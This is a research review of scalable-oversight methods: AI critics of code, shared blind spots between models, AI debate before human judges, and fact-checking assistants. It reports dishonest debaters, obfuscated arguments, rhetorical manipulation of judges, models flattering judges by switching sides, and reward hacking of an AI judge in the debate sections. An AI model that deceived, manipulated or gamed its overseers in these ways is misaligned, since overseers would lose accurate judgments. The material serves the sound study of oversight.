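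| Measure | Labelers alone | CriticGPT alone | Labelers with CriticGPT | Did the team beat the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs caught | Fewest | Many more | About as many as CriticGPT | No |
| Reviews that missed no severe problem | Fewest | More | About as many as CriticGPT | No |
| Reviews with an invented problem | Fewest | Most | In between | Yes |
| Reviews with an invented problem or a trivial complaint | Fewest | Most | In between | Yes |
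| Preferred to an unassisted labeler's review (natural bugs) | – | 62.8% | 60.4% | No |

Labelers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs. OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), said people with CriticGPT outperformed those without it 60% of the time. That figure appears to be the preference rate in the last row, not the share of correct verdicts.

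The people in these teams often deleted the model's comments and seldom added their own. This explains why the teams raised fewer false alarms but didn't catch more bugs.

McAleese and colleagues also tested labelers' verdicts directly, as *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) later did for fact-checking. Labelers saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem, only one of which passed all the tests, and had 20 minutes to pick that one. Critiques from an early version of the critic made no significant difference. The researchers suspected that the bugs were too hard for the critic as well, since ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce the solutions and the critic had only one try at each.

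Another result looks like better evidence that critiques improve verdicts. CriticGPT criticized some answers in ChatGPT's training data that a labeler had rated flawless. When other labelers reviewed these answers with the critique, they agreed in 24% of cases that it had identified a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, second labelers gave "flawless" answers similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. But the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticized, which were presumably worse than average, and reading an argument for a lower rating may have swayed the labelers. Having labelers review the same answers without the critique would separate these two explanations for the gap. Giving some labelers critiques of invented flaws would show how easily CriticGPT could mislead them.

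### Critics since 2025

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe OpenAI's next reviewer, which can search a whole code repository and run programs. They accepted that it would miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because engineers stop using a noisy tool. By their reasoning, a comment is worth making only if

$$P(\text{correct}) \times C_{\text{saved}} > C_{\text{checking}} + P(\text{incorrect}) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

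If catching a bug saves an hour, checking a comment takes ten minutes and a false alarm wastes another five, the comment is worth checking when its chance of being right is above about 23%. If catching the bug saves only 15 minutes, that threshold rises to 75%.

Engineers at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. This shows that they found the comments useful, but not that their own judgment of code improved. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee of safety. A developer quoted in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) similarly worried that reviewers would stop looking, assuming that if anything else were wrong, "the bot would have written it".

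Critics working alone have improved quickly. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on real bugs that developers had confirmed and fixed. The best reviewer named 71.9% of the bugs in its first five comments, up from 47.7% for a model released five months earlier. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) used a harder test, in which all the code changes had passed a benchmark's tests but some were still wrong by a stricter standard. Three Claude 5.5 models, each at three levels of effort, accepted wrong changes in 290 of 495 reviews (59%) and rejected correct ones in 27 of 315 (9%). Even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong changes. Some of these acceptances may be defensible, since the original request for 32 of the 55 wrong changes may not have required what the stricter test checked.

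There is less evidence on people who use critics. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), an experiment with 29 developers, those who started from a ChatGPT review found a significantly larger number of minor problems. They did not find a larger number of serious problems or save time, according to Yang and colleagues. The sample was small and the model is now old, so a current critic might well do better. But we can't tell from a critic's score when working alone how well a person will use its comments.

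### A missed flaw and a broken standard

All of these studies test whether a critic finds flaws in the work. A critique can also show labelers that a verdict conflicts with their own standard, sometimes in the same comment that points out a flaw.

A labeler might rate two answers that contain code. The first is a function that averages a list of numbers. The labeler gives it 4 out of 7 and writes that it crashes on an empty list because it never checks its input. The second is a function that converts a test score to a percentage of the maximum score. It also lacks an input check and crashes if the maximum is zero, but the labeler overlooks this and gives it 7. A critic model then generates a comment pointing out the missing check for zero.

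The comment reveals a bug that the labeler had missed, and it also makes the 7 hard to defend next to the 4. The labeler could lower the 7, decide that the 4 was too harsh, or explain that another part of the program already rules out a maximum of zero. In a study that counts bugs, the critic would get the same credit in either of the first two cases, or if the labeler changed neither rating. The critic never mentioned the first answer, so a labeler who had forgotten it might dismiss the comment as trivial.

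Catching more flaws doesn't necessarily make ratings more consistent. Suppose the two answers in each pair share a flaw, and a labeler catches each instance independently with probability $p$. The probability that the labeler catches the flaw in only one answer, and so treats the two differently, is $2p(1-p)$. If $p$ is 30%, this happens in 42% of pairs. If a critic raises $p$ to 70%, the labeler catches more than twice as many flaws but still treats the answers differently in 42% of pairs.

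### Do critics share the writer's blind spots?

A critic can't help in either way with a flaw it doesn't detect. CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same trained model, and OpenAI's newer reviewer is the same model that writes the code. Whatever leads a model to make a mistake might also lead it to overlook that mistake in review.

The CriticGPT experiments couldn't test well whether the critic shares ChatGPT's blind spots. Shared blind spots would matter most for mistakes that ChatGPT made and people missed. But people had inserted many of the bugs in the experiments, and a labeler had already caught the bugs that ChatGPT made itself.

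In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on mathematics, logic and factual questions and found evidence of shared blind spots. Models were more likely to accept a wrong answer from a model whose answers resembled their own, and checking helped most when the two models came from different families. Trębacz and colleagues saw a possible sign of the same problem. When they cut their reviewer's computing budget, its ability to find known bugs fell more for AI-written code than for human-written code.

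Using a critic from another company only partly solves the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer share more errors, but so do more accurate models, whoever developed them. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) also found that greater accuracy doesn't necessarily make AI judges' errors more independent, so three critics approving an answer may provide little more evidence than one.

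Other results suggest that a critic's ability matters at least as much as whether it is a different model from the one that wrote the work. In *ACT as Human* (2025), GPT-4o found 160 errors in its own answers about medical images, while five other models found 149 to 170. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code and documents written by a Claude model. Two reviews by that Claude model caught 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by an outside model caught 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

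Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had two models review both their own and each other's programs, without running them, on 116 programming problems. Their results imply these rates of repair:

| Reviewer | GPT-5.5's 33 wrong programs | Claude Opus 4.7's 10 wrong programs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 fixed (79%) | 3 fixed (30%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 21 fixed (64%) | 3 fixed (30%) |

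GPT-5.5 repaired most of its own mistakes, so a model clearly can correct errors that it made itself. To test for a weaker blind spot, let $d_{XY}$ be the share of model $Y$'s errors that reviewer $X$ fixes, and compute

$$(d_{AB} + d_{BA}) - (d_{AA} + d_{BB})$$

Differences in the reviewers' overall skill, or in how hard each model's errors are to fix, cancel out. A positive result means the reviewers did better on each other's errors than on their own. Here the result is $(79 + 30) - (30 + 64) = 15$ percentage points, which fits the objection, but it would have been negative if Claude had fixed two more of its own programs. Review by a different model can also make code worse. GPT-5.5 fixed three of Claude's programs but broke 13 that had worked.

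### Errors marked by experts

Repaired bugs are an imprecise measure of a critic's quality, because a reviewer who rewrites a program may fix a bug by luck. With a dataset in which experts have marked the errors, researchers can check whether a critic identified the actual flaw. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) assembled such data in *FindTheFlaws* for medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban. They scored models separately on recognizing that a solution was flawed and on naming the error. GPT-4o did about as well as some stronger models at recognizing flawed science solutions, but worse at naming the errors.

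The best model named the error in 80.4% of flawed medical answers, compared with 34.4% for a single clinician. It did much worse on a set of arguments that reached the right verdict about a program for the wrong reasons, naming the fault in 40.1% of them, compared with 26.4% for human experts. Someone who checks only whether a critic's verdict is correct would miss this kind of error.

To settle the question of blind spots, experts could mark several hundred natural mistakes by each of two models. Both models would then criticize all the answers, and researchers would compute the same difference from the share of marked errors that each critic named. The medical part of *FindTheFlaws* comes closest to the data this test needs, because its errors are real model mistakes. Many of the errors in the other parts are ones that experts wrote or that researchers prompted a model to add.

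The experts would need to work without AI help, or they might miss the same errors as the critics. They would also need clear rules about what counts as an error, since Shen and colleagues changed 11 of their 90 labels on rechecking. Labelers could then rate the same answers with critiques from either model, and the expert marks would show which of the labelers' revisions helped and which hurt.

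## Debates between AI systems before judges with prior beliefs

If a critic model invents a flaw, the overseer has to notice the mistake without help. In a debate between two AI systems, the opponent is meant to point it out. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models on the judge's verdicts, in the hope that arguments which survive an able opponent will be honest. The proposal depends on the claim that, in such debates, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

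### Why a lie should be harder to defend

Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below a million. The judge can add, and can test whether a single number is prime, but has no time to test them all. The first debater gives a total, and separate totals for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the overall total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong too, and the second debater says which. The first debater then splits that half, and the process repeats. After about 20 splits, only one number is in dispute, and the judge tests it. A debater that starts with a false total will lose if its opponent can find the error at each step.

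In general, suppose each debater makes one statement about a question $q$, and let $H(q,x,y) = 1$ if the judge sides with the first debater after hearing its statement $x$ and the reply $y$. The first debater can be sure of winning only if

$$\exists x\ \forall y:\ H(q,x,y) = 1$$

This means some statement must convince the judge whatever the opponent replies. Longer debates add more statements and replies to the formula. Irving and colleagues proved that with perfect debaters, a judge with little computing time could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

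They called this an analogy, because human judges are not algorithms and real arguments rarely split so neatly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes one way the method can fail, called an obfuscated argument. A dishonest debater builds a case with a hidden error, and the opponent can't efficiently show the judge which step is false.

Irving and colleagues' everyday example is closer to an overseer's work. One debater recommends Alaska for a vacation and the other recommends Bali. The judge leans toward Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first debater points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second debater replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge presumably already knew that a trip abroad requires a passport, but hadn't applied this to Bali. The losing debater has a reason to look for such an oversight, because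 the oversight is why it's losing.

Debaters have that incentive only for gaps that could change the current verdict. If a labeler's judgment today conflicts with one from last week, a debater gains from mentioning the conflict only when it helps its own side. It also can't mention the conflict unless it has seen last week's record.

Early tests of debate gave mixed results. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked judges questions about stories they had not read. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between people who had read the stories, but debates between GPT-4 debaters gave no advantage over the study's comparison procedure. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that AI debaters with access to the text helped weaker judges. Kenton and colleagues found that when the debaters had no such private information, debate gave no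 consistent gain over asking an AI judge directly.

Most of these experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an assigned answer that is correct half the time. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, where a labeler deals with one system and can't tell its true answers from its plausible but false ones.

### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

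The judges of those stories had almost no opinion beforehand. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) wanted judges with prior beliefs. They surveyed 650 Americans and chose 68, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. The study used 121 claims from a dataset that experts had checked against scientific articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks.

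In each session, the judge first marked a claim true or false and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then argued for three rounds, either as two opposing debaters or as one consultant, and the judge could ask questions after each round. GPT-4o could cite real web pages, including some that contained misinformation. After the third round, the judge answered again. There were 448 sessions with debaters and 448 with a consultant.

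Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. Mainstream judges were 71.1% accurate after debate and 55.9% accurate after consultancy, a gap of 15.2 points. Skeptical judges improved under both procedures, reaching 69.0% after debate and 64.3% after consultancy, a gap of 4.7 points.

Rahman and colleagues report two incompatible significance levels for the gap between debate and consultancy among skeptics. A chart caption gives p < 0.01, but the text gives p = 0.2 and calls the gap not significant. The text's value is much closer to the p-value of about 0.3 obtained by comparing 69.0% of 216 sessions with 64.3% of 221. Even 0.3 is too low, because the calculation treats several sessions with one judge as independent. So the experiment doesn't establish that debate beats consultancy for skeptics, or that skeptics benefit less than mainstream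 judges, a difference for which the test gave p = 0.13.

Two of the published transcripts show how a debate can change a judge's mind. In one, a mainstream judge began by rejecting the claim that most people who recover from the virus make antibodies. The debater defending the judge's view cited a study in which 94% of patients had raised antibody levels, and stressed the exceptions. The other debater replied that 94% is clearly most patients, and the judge switched to the right answer.

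In the other debate, a skeptical judge correctly rejected the claim that men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure. The debater defending that answer conceded that men may produce more at first, but argued that women's antibodies last longer. The judge decided this debater had changed the subject, and switched to the wrong answer with much more confidence. That counts as a harmful revision, but the judge's reasoning was fair given the concession. The result may be due more to the debater's poor defense, or to a doubtful label in the dataset, than to the judge.

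### Where the gain in accuracy came from

The published percentages are detailed enough to work out how many answers changed in each direction, as are those from a newer experiment by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote pairs of statements on scientific topics that most people know little about, such as quantum computers and mirror-image molecules, and Claude Opus 4.5 argued for them. Each participant judged only one session. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the main debate condition and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% in consultancy.

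| Experiment | Procedure | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

Debate's advantage over consultancy came from fewer harmful revisions. It did not correct a larger share of wrong answers in either experiment. For example, Rahman and colleagues' mainstream judges made helpful revisions in about 15% of sessions under both procedures, but they made harmful revisions in 8.6% of debate sessions and 22.9% of consultancy sessions.

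It makes sense that debate prevented harmful revisions, because one side always defends the judge's initial answer, whereas only the judge can oppose a consultant that attacks a right answer. If debate had only made judges stubborn, it would also have prevented many helpful revisions. It prevented almost none in Rahman and colleagues' data, so the judges must have been telling good arguments from bad ones to some extent.

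However, the two procedures are hard to compare because Rahman and colleagues did not assign judges to them at random. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favoring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore a more careful group, and they already had practice with an AI adviser that might be arguing for a falsehood. Either difference could have reduced harmful revisions. Comparing the same 51 people's results under both procedures would remove the effect of selection but not the effect of practice.

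Carro and colleagues' experiment avoids both problems by using different people for each procedure, but the groups were small and started from different levels. The gap between the final scores, 57.6% and 48.8%, is small enough that it could be chance. The revisions are better evidence, since people in the debate group corrected wrong answers far more often than they abandoned right ones, while people in the consultancy group did both at nearly the same rate.

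Debate also improved calibration, the match between how sure judges were and how often they were right. Rahman and colleagues measured it with the Brier score,

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - o_i)^2$$

where $c_i$ is the judge's confidence as a fraction, and $o_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and someone who always reports 50% confidence scores 0.25. The score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 in debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 in consultancy. After talking to a consultant, then, judges' confidence was a worse guide than no information at all. Carro and colleagues saw much the same thing. Their consultancy judges became 16 points more confident on average while their accuracy fell slightly.

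Even after debates, Rahman and colleagues' judges were overconfident, especially when they reported more than 80% confidence.

### How far one consultant can move a judge

Rahman and colleagues assigned the consultant's side at random, so their consultancy sessions also measure steering. The sessions show what happened when the AI supported the judge's first answer and when it opposed that answer.

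| Judge's first answer | Consultant's position | Sessions | Judge changed the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Agreed, and was right | 135 | 10.4% |
| Wrong | Agreed, and was wrong | 90 | 18.9% |
| Wrong | Disagreed, and was right | 83 | 74.7% |
| Right | Disagreed, and was wrong | 140 | 50.7% |

When a consultant argued against a judge's first answer, the judge switched in 74.7% of sessions where the consultant was right and 50.7% where it was wrong. The difference suggests that judges could partly tell a good case from a bad one, but they still gave up a right answer about half the time. Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement often triggered resistance, yet judges dropped their first answer in 60% of the sessions overall where the consultant opposed it.

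Across all four rows, judges ended with the right answer in 84% of sessions when the consultant argued for it and 37% when the consultant argued against it. At least about 46% of the verdicts would therefore have changed if the consultant had argued the opposite side. That is close to the 43% implied by Krügel and colleagues' trolley experiment, even though these questions had factual answers and the judges could question the AI.

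Skeptics were harder to mislead than mainstream judges. When the consultant was wrong, they gave up a right answer in 39% of sessions, compared with 61% for mainstream judges. They yielded to a right consultant almost as often as mainstream judges did (72% against 78%). Perhaps people who distrust official accounts also distrust a fluent AI. However, a consultant that is wrong half the time is a harsh test, and confirmation bias may matter more with an assistant that is mostly correct.

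### Detective stories with one side manipulated

A judge in a debate hears both sides, so steering can only come from how they argue. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether rhetorical tricks could change the verdict in debates about four detective stories with known solutions. One AI accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, both using the same facts. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments using one of four techniques.

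- Anchoring changes where information appears, so that early impressions dominate later judgment.
- Verbosity makes the argument longer.
- The fallacy technique adds faulty reasoning, such as a straw man or a false choice between two options.
- Jargon adds technical or legal language that contributes no substance.

For each story, each technique was used by the honest side in two versions of the debate and by the dishonest side in two others. With one unmodified debate per story, this gave $4 \times (1 + 4 \times 2 \times 2) = 68$ debates. The analysis included 369 people, who each read one debate and named the culprit. They received a 50-cent bonus if they were right.

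To measure the effect, Liu and colleagues called the first speaker's side A and fitted the model

$$P(\text{judge picks A}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta X)$$

where $X$ is 1 if the researchers manipulated side A, −1 if they manipulated the other side, and 0 if they manipulated neither. The reported shift is

$$\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\sigma(\alpha+\beta) - \sigma(\alpha-\beta)\right]$$

The effect was 8.6 percentage points toward the manipulated side, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. Because of the factor of one half, moving the manipulation from one side to the other changes the verdict by twice as much, about 17 points. This second figure is the fairer one to compare with the 46 points for consultants. The tasks differ too much for a precise comparison, but a debater using tricks seems to sway a judge less than a consultant with no opponent does.

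No single technique had a significant effect. The estimates ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, and the data couldn't show whether any technique worked better than another. The verbosity condition also gave the manipulated side an extra supporting reason, so some of those judges may have responded to that reason rather than to the length of the argument.

Liu and colleagues also screened the debates before showing them to people. Six AI models judged each manipulated version, and it passed only if at least one model moved toward the manipulated side and none moved away. The researchers rewrote the versions that failed. The 8.6-point effect therefore comes from manipulations that had already worked on at least one AI judge, and a random piece of jargon would probably have a smaller effect. But training a model to win debates would also select for manipulations that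 work, so the screened sample may be a reasonable approximation of what a trained debater would produce.

A more serious limitation is that the opponent could not respond to the rewritten arguments. Liu and colleagues changed one side's speeches but left the other side's as they were in the original debate, so the opponent never told the judge that an argument was a straw man or that a technical term meant nothing. Debate is supposed to work because opponents point out such flaws. The experiment shows that people are vulnerable to tricks that nobody points out, but not how much of the effect would remain if the opponent replied well.

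Pointing out a debater's biased style to judges might help. In a study by Liu and colleagues, only 30% of participants could say which side had used a biased style, and they picked that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. However, the researchers asked about bias after the verdict, and someone who has just rejected an argument may be quicker to call it biased.

Judges were also right more often when the honest side spoke first (63% against 41%). But the speaking order was fixed within each story, with the honest side going first in two stories and second in the other two, so the gap may be due to the first two stories being easier.

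### How debate can help and still be open to manipulation

Rahman and colleagues compared judges before and after a debate, and debate with consultancy. Liu and colleagues compared debates with and without manipulation, but did not ask judges for a verdict beforehand. Debate could improve judgments on average while still favoring the side that is better at manipulation.

The effect of manipulation on oversight depends on which side uses it. Suppose the 8.6-point shift applied to Rahman and colleagues' debates. If honest and dishonest debaters used manipulation equally often, the gains and losses would roughly cancel, and accuracy would stay near 70%. If only dishonest debaters used it, accuracy would fall to about 61.5%, slightly below the 63.2% that judges reached before the debates.

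Neither experiment trained its debaters, so neither shows which of these is more likely. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) has some evidence from mathematics, with a weaker AI model as the judge. A single model trained to satisfy this judge soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. When the model had to face a critic during training, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the answers became more accurate. But the researchers warn that without limits on the players, the critic may learn to exploit the judge instead. Mathematics is also a favorable case, because it leaves less room for rhetoric than an argument about who committed a crime.

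AI judges may not be a good guide to human ones. Models that already answer most questions correctly have little room to improve through debate and can become less accurate. Carro and colleagues found that debate significantly improved GPT-5.2's accuracy, from 84.9% to 90.4%, when the model judged without an assigned opinion. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that could have been chance, and none of the three small open models they tested improved significantly.

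### Accuracy without a test of consistency

None of these results shows that judges became more consistent. Liu and colleagues' participants gave only one verdict each, so there was no second verdict to compare it with. Rahman and colleagues' data were better suited to testing consistency, because debate judges assessed almost nine claims each, which the researchers had matched to the judges' survey answers about COVID-19. A skeptic might have said in the survey that masks offer no protection and later agreed that surgical masks block more aerosols than cloth ones. Those answers seem inconsistent unless the skeptic thinks that blocking aerosols doesn't matter. But the researchers scored each verdict against the answer key and didn't check whether each person's answers were consistent with one another.

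Carro and colleagues came closest, in a condition with 89 people that tested whether a debate's effect carried over to a related question. For example, participants might read a debate about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them. They then answered whether a supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. Someone who concludes from the debate that supersonic passenger travel was real should be less inclined to think it was still being tested in 2000.

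Accuracy on the second question was 58.4%, almost the same as in the main debate condition. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit transfers, but the score was not significantly different from guessing. They also didn't ask the original question again, so we can't tell how many people accepted the debated claim and then gave an answer inconsistent with it.

A direct test would have people judge pairs of linked items before and after a debate about only one item in each pair. Researchers could count the pairs of judgments that conflict with a principle the person accepts, and use an answer key to see whether resolving the conflict made the answers more accurate. A comparison group would judge the items twice without a debate.

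### Debating questions of value

In their 2026 experiment, Carro and colleagues left out questions that no answer key can settle, because a change of mind on them wouldn't show that the person's judgment had improved. One such question is whether a chatbot should help someone break a promise to a friend in order to obey a minor law.

The same group had already tried debates about values in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025). These debates have no correct answer, but a debater can still be insincere by arguing for a position it would otherwise reject. The researchers asked four models 300 questions about moral dilemmas and contested opinions, repeating and rewording each one, and kept the 145 on which no model changed its answer. They treated these answers as the models' beliefs. They then described to each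 model a judge who was likely to disagree with it, and let the model choose which side to defend.

The models often switched to the side the judge was supposed to favor, but seldom did so when the researchers left out the description of the judge. Yet they won debates more often when defending their own stable answers, which Carro and colleagues take as support for the idea that lying is harder.

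The judge was also a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and may have already shared most of the debaters' opinions, as models often do. That would also explain why debaters won more often with their own views. Despite the description, the judge had no instructions to hold any particular view, yet it picked the same side in about 85% of repeated debates on a question, whichever models were arguing. A separate model that compared individual arguments preferred the ones that went against the debater's own view, rating them clearer and more relevant. This is evidence against the idea that insincere arguments are worse.

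No people judged these debates, so they provide little evidence about how a debate would affect an overseer's values. The results do suggest that developers should assign each debater a side, because models that choose their own may both argue for whatever the judge wants to hear. They also suggest having debaters write their arguments simultaneously, because the AI judge favored the second debater in nearly every pairing of models when that debater could read the first one's argument before replying.

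Within those limits, debate can still help judges with a question of value. Part of the disagreement is often factual, such as whether a warning would actually stop anyone from misusing an answer, and researchers can check judges' accuracy on that part. Debate can also give judges a strong case against their first reaction, which is what Irving and Askell meant by asking for a preference in light of an argument. To check whether the debaters are steering the judges, researchers could assign the more persuasive model to one side for half of the judges and to the other side for the rest, then see whether judges tend to favor whichever side it argues.

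Using debate to find a judge's inconsistencies would bring back the problem of flattery. A debater has to see the judge's earlier verdicts to point out that today's conflicts with last month's, but those verdicts would also help it guess what the judge wants to hear. Rahman and colleagues tried something similar with AI judges that imitated their human participants. Accuracy was 78.5% when the debaters knew the judge's background and beliefs and 77.3% when they didn't, so the information did no visible harm in that test. With human judges and questions of value, it would be safer to show both debaters and the judge the same complete record. If one debater quoted it selectively, the other could object and the judge could check.

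## Fact-checking assistants and how much of their opinion to show

Each side in a debate argues for a conclusion, but an assistant can also present evidence without one. If a labeler has to decide whether a chatbot's statement is true, the assistant could show only what it finds on the web, or it could add its reasoning, verdict and a confidence score. Several experiments have varied how much of this people see and compared their answers with known correct ones.

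### Why a person with an AI can do worse than the AI

Adding a person to a good AI often makes the result worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments and expressed each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual results vary. People working with an AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but they did worse by 0.23 than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to gain when people were better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better. (The labelers who used CriticGPT fit this pattern, since they caught more bugs than unassisted labelers but no more than CriticGPT did.)

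Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents repeat the review for generative AI and found much the same pattern. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that allowed the comparison, they did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. Results were better where people and AI divided the work, though this doesn't show that dividing it was the cause. AI also improved people's performance more when it gave explanations, but this may only be because people followed a stronger AI more often.

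### Sending people the sentences an AI is unsure about

An overseer who is weaker than the AI overall may still be stronger on some items. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to identify those items in advance. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged whether each sentence was accurate, and their majority verdict served as the correct answer.

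The researchers then trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to check sentences in five steps.

1. It splits the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searches the web for evidence for and against each claim.
3. It copies out the most relevant quotations word for word, with links.
4. It explains whether each claim is true, citing the quotations.
5. It gives a verdict on the whole sentence, which counts as accurate only if every claim is.

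They ran this checker 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the majority verdict of the rest. The AI's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with the majority, so it could range from 50% to 100%.

The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. People recruited through Prolific, who had no special training in fact-checking, averaged 75.1%. Taking a majority vote among several people raised this to 80.6% (84.7% in the appendix), still below the AI.

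Confidence-based routing uses the AI's verdict when its confidence is above a threshold and the people's majority vote when it isn't. With a threshold of 62%, people decided 280 sentences. On these, their majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%, so routing improved overall accuracy by

$$\frac{280}{1918} \times (71.3\% - 60.5\%) \approx 1.6 \text{ percentage points}$$

This routing raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. It helped because the AI's confidence was a reasonable guide to its accuracy, and because people and the AI had difficulty with different sentences. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a similar benefit from combining doctors' diagnoses with AI ones, since doctors and AI systems make different errors.

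When raters could also see the AI's search results and quotations, their majority vote on the 280 sentences was right 84.5% of the time, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%. But the assisted raters were more experienced, because their ratings came from a later round open to everyone who had already taken part, while the unassisted ratings came from the first round. In the final round, practiced raters reached 90.3% with routing but no assistance, and 90.5% with the search results and quotations. Practice may therefore explain much of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%.

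Jain and colleagues also chose the threshold using the same sentences they reported results on, which makes routing look somewhat better than it is. The threshold worked again with new ratings in the final round, but nobody has tested it on new sentences.

### Nine ways to show the same research

The researchers compared ten groups, averaging 72 people each, to find out which parts of the AI's output helped. One group worked unassisted, and each of the others saw different parts of the output. The table shows how often individual raters were right about the 280 low-confidence sentences. Figures marked "about" are estimates based on the published averages and regression results.

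| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| All of these and a confidence score | About 69% | 84% | About 46% |
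| Only the overall verdict and confidence score | About 68% | Improved | About 53% |
| Two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

The other three forms showed either the verdict alone or reasoning without a verdict. They helped when the AI was right, and they didn't significantly reduce accuracy when it was wrong.

We can also use the table to estimate how often raters gave the same answer as the AI, whether or not they could see its verdict. The AI was right about 60.5% of these sentences and wrong about 39.5%. If a rater's answer is wrong when the AI's is also wrong, the two must agree, so

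$$\text{agreement} = 0.605 \times a_{\text{right}} + 0.395 \times (1 - a_{\text{wrong}})$$

where $a_{\text{right}}$ and $a_{\text{wrong}}$ are the accuracies in the last two columns. Unassisted raters agreed with the AI about 58% of the time. With the quotations this rose to 62%, and with the reasoning and verdicts as well it rose to 74%. The reasoning and verdicts therefore came with a shift of about 15 points toward the AI's answer and only 2.5 points toward the correct one. With quotations alone, raters moved four points toward the AI and six toward the truth. (These agreement figures are slightly too high, because the researchers counted "can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer.)

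The harm from reasoning and verdicts is better established than the benefit of quotations. When the AI was wrong, showing its reasoning and verdicts caused a large and highly significant drop in accuracy, which appeared again in a separate group that could double its pay by reaching 80% accuracy. Quotations were the only one of nine forms of assistance to beat no assistance significantly overall (p = 0.023), but with nine comparisons there is a fair chance that one will look significant by luck. Among people offered the bonus, those with quotations scored 72.4% and those without scored 68.9%, a difference that could easily be chance.

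The form with two opposing outputs was a simple one-round debate, and it neither helped nor misled raters. It had twice as much text as any other form, and many raters may have ignored it.

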